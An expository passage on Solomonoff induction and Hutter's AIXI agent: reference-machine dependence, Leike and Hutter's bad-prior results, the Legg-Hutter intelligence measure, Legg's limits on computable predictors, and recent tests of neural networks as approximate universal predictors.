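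Sterkenburg also reports a dilemma from the philosopher Neth, in which defenders of Solomonoff induction cannot rely on two of their replies at once. One reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering in the limit, and the other is that computable approximations can stand in for the incomputable ideal. The replies conflict because two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions.

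### The defence

Rathmanner and Hutter start from the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, and that a rational agent's beliefs must obey the probability axioms. Such an agent needs a prior, and they compare the universal prior ξ to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms within which mathematicians can formulate all of mathematics. The comparison is apt because ξ covers every computable hypothesis, and set theory is likewise universal because of how much it can express. But mathematicians still have to assume the axioms of set theory, so the comparison is compatible with Sterkenburg's claim that ξ is not free of assumptions.

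Their treatise also requires that a prior not depend on how someone describes the problem. Legg's dissertation gives the example of a coin of unknown bias θ. Spreading belief evenly over θ gives a 50 per cent chance that θ is below 1/2. Spreading it evenly over the square root of θ, which looks just as neutral, gives 71 per cent. The universal prior largely avoids this problem because a short program can translate one description into the other, so the weights change by at most a constant factor. This is a clear advantage over an even spread, but it does not help in choosing a machine, since the prior based on V has the same property.

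Solomonoff considered the dependence on the machine useful. Researchers can build what they already know about a problem into the machine by giving short codes to the concepts they expect to need. If they choose well, the true source has a shorter description and the prediction errors shrink.

Ebtekar and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They grant that simplicity depends on the language, and that one can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity in some language. They also rule out choosing a language by its track record, since an observer who treats every succession of problems alike learns no more than the one who treated every sequence of tosses alike. They propose giving the machine access to everything the observer can consult, such as a snapshot of the web. A program is then short if it can fetch what it needs. For example, a short command can download the text of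 *Hamlet*, which would take many bits to write out.

If the universal predictor has the information the observer could already look up, a rival can beat it only by about as much as the rival's code reveals about the data beyond that information. A program that contains next year's sports results would win easily, but nobody has a way to write it. This bound can be much tighter than the rival's complexity, K(ρ), because a long string of irrelevant random bits makes a program far more complex without improving its predictions.

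That is the strongest form of the defence, and it explains why realistic competitors will not predict much better than an observer with a sensible machine. The defence still leaves an additive constant that depends on the underlying machine. Two observers with different background information can also disagree about the fifth toss, and the theorem's guarantee covers both.

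## From prediction to universal agents

In Solomonoff's theory, an observer watches a sequence and cannot change it. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter extended the theory to agents whose actions affect what they see next. Legg later wrote his doctoral thesis on those agents under Hutter's supervision.

### From Auckland to Lugano

Few records cover the years between Legg's two degrees. Legg says in an interview on a fan wiki, Fandom's *Scenario*, that he worked as a database programmer for two and a half years after his master's. His report with Calude and Jürgensen came out in 1999. The next year, Hutter published *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Before presenting its model of an agent, the paper gives a short history of induction that ends with Solomonoff's theory.

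Legg wrote in his dissertation that he did nearly all of his doctoral research at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano, Switzerland, over about four years, which suggests he arrived around 2004. The earliest joint paper with Hutter that the dissertation cites is also from that year. In 2007 he and Hutter wrote the encyclopedia article on algorithmic probability with Vitányi. Small parts of the dissertation's second chapter, which builds up to Hutter's agent, come from that article and from the Auckland thesis.

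Legg doesn't explain in his dissertation's preface or acknowledgements how he first came across Solomonoff's theory or Hutter's work. Hutter's theory of agents probably interested him because it builds on Solomonoff induction, the subject of his master's thesis, but this is a guess.

### How AIXI picks an action

Hutter's agent is called AIXI. In each cycle it takes an action, and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. Almost any task can be described this way, and Legg's examples range from playing chess to writing an award-winning novel.

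Whether an agent earns "as much as possible" depends on how much future rewards count. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that averages 0.1 per cycle while it explores for 90 cycles, then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has 50 and the explorer has 19. After 1,000 cycles, the first has 500 and the explorer has 919. In the theory, the reward in each cycle is therefore multiplied by a discount, γ. If each discount is a fixed fraction of the one before, the explorer's discounted total is higher only when that fraction is above about 0.991.

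Writing a for actions, x for percepts and r for rewards, AIXI's first action is

argmax_a₁ Σ_x₁ max_a₂ Σ_x₂ … max_aₘ Σ_xₘ (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ) × ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)

as m, the number of cycles the agent looks ahead, grows without limit. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ) is the probability of those percepts if the agent takes those actions. It is the same weighted sum as in Solomonoff induction, except that each hypothesis is now an environment that responds to actions.
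- The bracket is the total discounted reward in that possible future.
- Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max picks the best action to take once the earlier percepts are known.
- The argmax returns the first action that leads to the highest total.

After each percept, AIXI updates ξ on the history so far and repeats the calculation. Hutter obtained the rule by writing down what an agent would do if it knew the true environment μ, then replacing μ with ξ.

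The order of the sums and maxima matters. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, the agent can open only one, and two cycles remain. Opening a door immediately earns 1/2 on average. The agent could instead spend the first cycle reading a sign that names the right door. That earns nothing at first, but whichever door the sign names, the best next action earns 1. Ignoring discounts, reading the sign is worth twice as much. AIXI reads it without needing a separate rule for exploration. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI explores when the information is likely to bring more reward later and stops once it is certain enough.

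### When a mistake is permanent

Legg's dissertation uses an example from Hutter in which an agent must choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to heaven, where rewards are plentiful forever, and the other to hell, where there are none. The agent can't go back. An agent that knows the environment picks heaven, but AIXI has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, whatever it learns comes too late. No cleverer agent could avoid the problem, because swapping the doors gives another computable environment, and any agent that picks heaven in one picks hell in the other.

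Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not guarantee that an agent will behave well. An observer still receives the next bit after a wrong prediction, but an agent's wrong action can cut off both the reward and the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own course of action but may never find out what a different course would have brought.

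A badly chosen reference machine therefore does much more damage to an agent than to an observer. The machine V described earlier caused the observer to make one terrible prediction before the evidence corrected the error, but Leike and Hutter built a prior whose effect on AIXI can last forever.

They start with any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that a program can follow, however bad the rule is. They then construct an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the old mixture ξ by ε/2, where ε is a small number. As long as the agent follows the policy, the new environment and the old mixture assign the same probabilities to every percept, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other.

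If ε = 0.01, the agent always assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to being sent to hell if it disobeys. On a scale from 0 to 1, disobeying can be worth at most 0.0099, so the agent obeys whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. The new prior is still universal, and a machine for it needs fewer than ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, about half as many as V needs.

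This can ruin even sequence prediction. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. The policy's average reward is 1/3, well above 0.01, so AIXI keeps following it and predicts less accurately than random guessing. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem, because the threat affects later rewards.

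AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property when the class includes all computable environments, so it does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. Given any policy and a supposedly superior rival, there is a computable environment that rewards whatever the policy does at the point where the two first differ, and punishes everything else.

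The other guarantee is more informative. If some agent can eventually match the fully informed agent in every environment of a class, then an agent built like AIXI, with a mixture over that class, can too. But the heaven and hell example shows that no single agent can do this in every computable environment.

Forcing the agent to explore more helps. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance converges to the optimum on any reference machine. But to achieve this, it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where no action can earn any reward and so every action is optimal.

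### A score for intelligence

If AIXI is an ideal agent, the theory behind it might also measure how close other agents come. In the dissertation, Legg draws on many existing definitions to describe intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg-Hutter measure turns this into a number:

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

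Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Legg describes the formulation as his own way of expressing an ordering of agents that Hutter had already defined.

A toy case with two environments shows how the weights work.

| Agent | Reward in the simpler environment (weight 1/2) | Reward in the more complex one (weight 1/4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
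| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.325 |

Agent A wins because it does better in the simpler environment, even though B earns more in total. A different reference machine could swap the two weights, and then B would win 0.5 to 0.3.

The most serious criticism of the measure is that it depends on the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI built on one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

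*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote with Genewein and others, discusses a related complaint, that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong test for systems meant to be useful in this one. Genewein and colleagues reply that narrowing the class of environments would add strong assumptions, and that choosing a different reference machine is a gentler way to emphasize some environments over others. They grant that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. That is a sensible way to build a system, but it does not answer the charge that the score is subjective, because it replaces a neutral choice of machine with a choice of data.

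### Why a universal predictor cannot be simple

No program can compute AIXI or Solomonoff's predictions. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg gave a largely negative answer to those who hope for a computable theory that is nearly as general and just as elegant. In the paper, a predictor has learned a sequence if it gets every bit right after some point. Predictors may use unlimited time, memory and data.

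Even so, every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. The proof is a diagonal argument like the one that ruled out a universal computable measure. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor outputs when given the previous bits, starting from the empty string. For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and then always repeats the last bit will get every bit of 101010… wrong. Predictors that give probabilities instead of definite answers also fail on some computable sequence, as the earlier argument showed.

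A program can run a predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, which generates a sequence the predictor always gets wrong. This program is longer than the predictor by only a constant c, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n − c.

Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than this is enough. It stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print endless sequences. At each step it runs all programs up to that length in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits, then copies the next bit from one that matches the data so far. Eventually only the right sequence is left. There is no general way to compute h, so we can know that this predictor exists without knowing how to write it.

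Powerful predictors are also hard to recognise. Legg proves that any consistent formal system rich enough to state the question has a limit. For any n above it, no particular program can be proved within the system to learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose such proofs existed for a very large n. A short program could search through all possible proofs and print the first predictor shown to work. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the earlier result that such a predictor has no short description. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1000 for reasonable choices.

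These results have limited practical importance because the sequences that demand complex predictors are so slow to compute. Legg proves that one fixed, simple predictor can learn any sequence for which some program prints the first n bits within 2^n steps, for all large enough n. That probably covers every sequence anyone will ever need to predict. To predict the next bit after n bits, however, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which is infeasible for even a few dozen bits. Computing time and the amount of data limit prediction in practice much more than the predictor's complexity does, and Legg suggests that future theory should restrict both the sequences and the predictors.

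The limit on proofs does not prevent anyone from building a strong predictor and testing it. Legg expected the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental at some point.

### Approximating Solomonoff induction with neural networks

The experiments now centre on training large neural networks to predict sequences from many different sources. An earlier computable version of AIXI, which Veness and colleagues published in 2011, used a much smaller mixture of hypotheses and planned by sampling possible futures.

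Suppose each training sequence comes from a randomly drawn source. The predictor with the lowest average log loss is then the Bayesian mixture of all the sources, weighted by how often training draws them. If the sources were random programs with Solomonoff's weights, a perfectly trained network would predict as ξ does. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review work on this idea and argue that training a network to predict the next token across diverse tasks implicitly teaches it to compress data algorithmically. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues for a similar view. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) also tries to approximate the ideal compressor with a neural network.

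*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* works out how much prediction error imperfect training can add. Let η be the network's total expected log loss above that of the ideal mixture, in bits. The extra squared error, averaged over sources in proportion to their weights, is at most a small multiple of η. For a single rare source, the extra error can be about η divided by the source's weight.

A network can have an excellent average score and still lack the guarantee that makes Solomonoff induction attractive, which covers each computable source individually. Suppose a deterministic source has a weight of one in a million, and its sequence opens with a string that the mixture also gives a probability of about one in a million. The ideal mixture makes at most 19 wrong guesses on this sequence. Suppose also that a network matches the mixture everywhere, except that after this opening it assigns a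 probability of 50 per cent to each of the next 10,000 bits. Training sequences almost never begin with that opening, so the fault adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss. But on this source, the network can only guess at random for 10,000 bits.

Acting on the predictions can make the problem worse. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, considers an agent that plans with an approximate model. Planning favours actions whose results the model overestimates, and these may be rare in the training data. If the agent reaches some situations κ times as often as the training behaviour did, the worst-case error can grow by a factor of κ on top of the penalty for a rare source. If training never reached a situation, κ is infinite. The two penalties do not always multiply, because the rarity of the source matters only once the observations begin to reveal it. Suwandi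 shows that planning can still work if the agent is unlikely to enter situations that the training data cover poorly.

Other researchers have tested how closely existing language models follow the ideal. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a tiny universal machine and computed the exact Bayesian predictions under a prior that favours short programs. They compared these predictions with language models' answers. The models answered up to 92 per cent of the questions correctly. But in 45 of the 46 set-ups where the models' probabilities were available, those probabilities were further from the exact predictions than equal probabilities for 0, 1 and stopping would have been. Larger models were more accurate, but their probabilities were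 no closer to the exact predictions.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The prompts did not describe the machine or the prior, and Ozelim and Zenil stress that what counts as a short program could reasonably differ for a model trained on human text. The mismatch partly reflects the old problem of choosing a reference machine.

A related test largely avoids that problem by checking for dominance. A mixture that gives another predictor a weight of 1/10 trails it by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, on any data. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, compared 26 language model versions with a very simple method that predicts each symbol from how often it has already appeared. After only 24 symbols, the best model trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

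Three of the models leveled off 7 to 13 bits behind the rival over 256 symbols, as a mixture would if it gave the rival a weight below 1/10. Others kept falling further behind, which a mixture with a reasonable weight on the rival should not do. Zenil and colleagues conclude that predicting the next token does not by itself implement Solomonoff induction. This fits the theory of the trained mixture, because a network learns the weights of its training data, and ordinary text is not the output of random programs. Streams of digits from tiny programs are probably rare in that text, and an approximate predictor can make its worst errors on rare sources.
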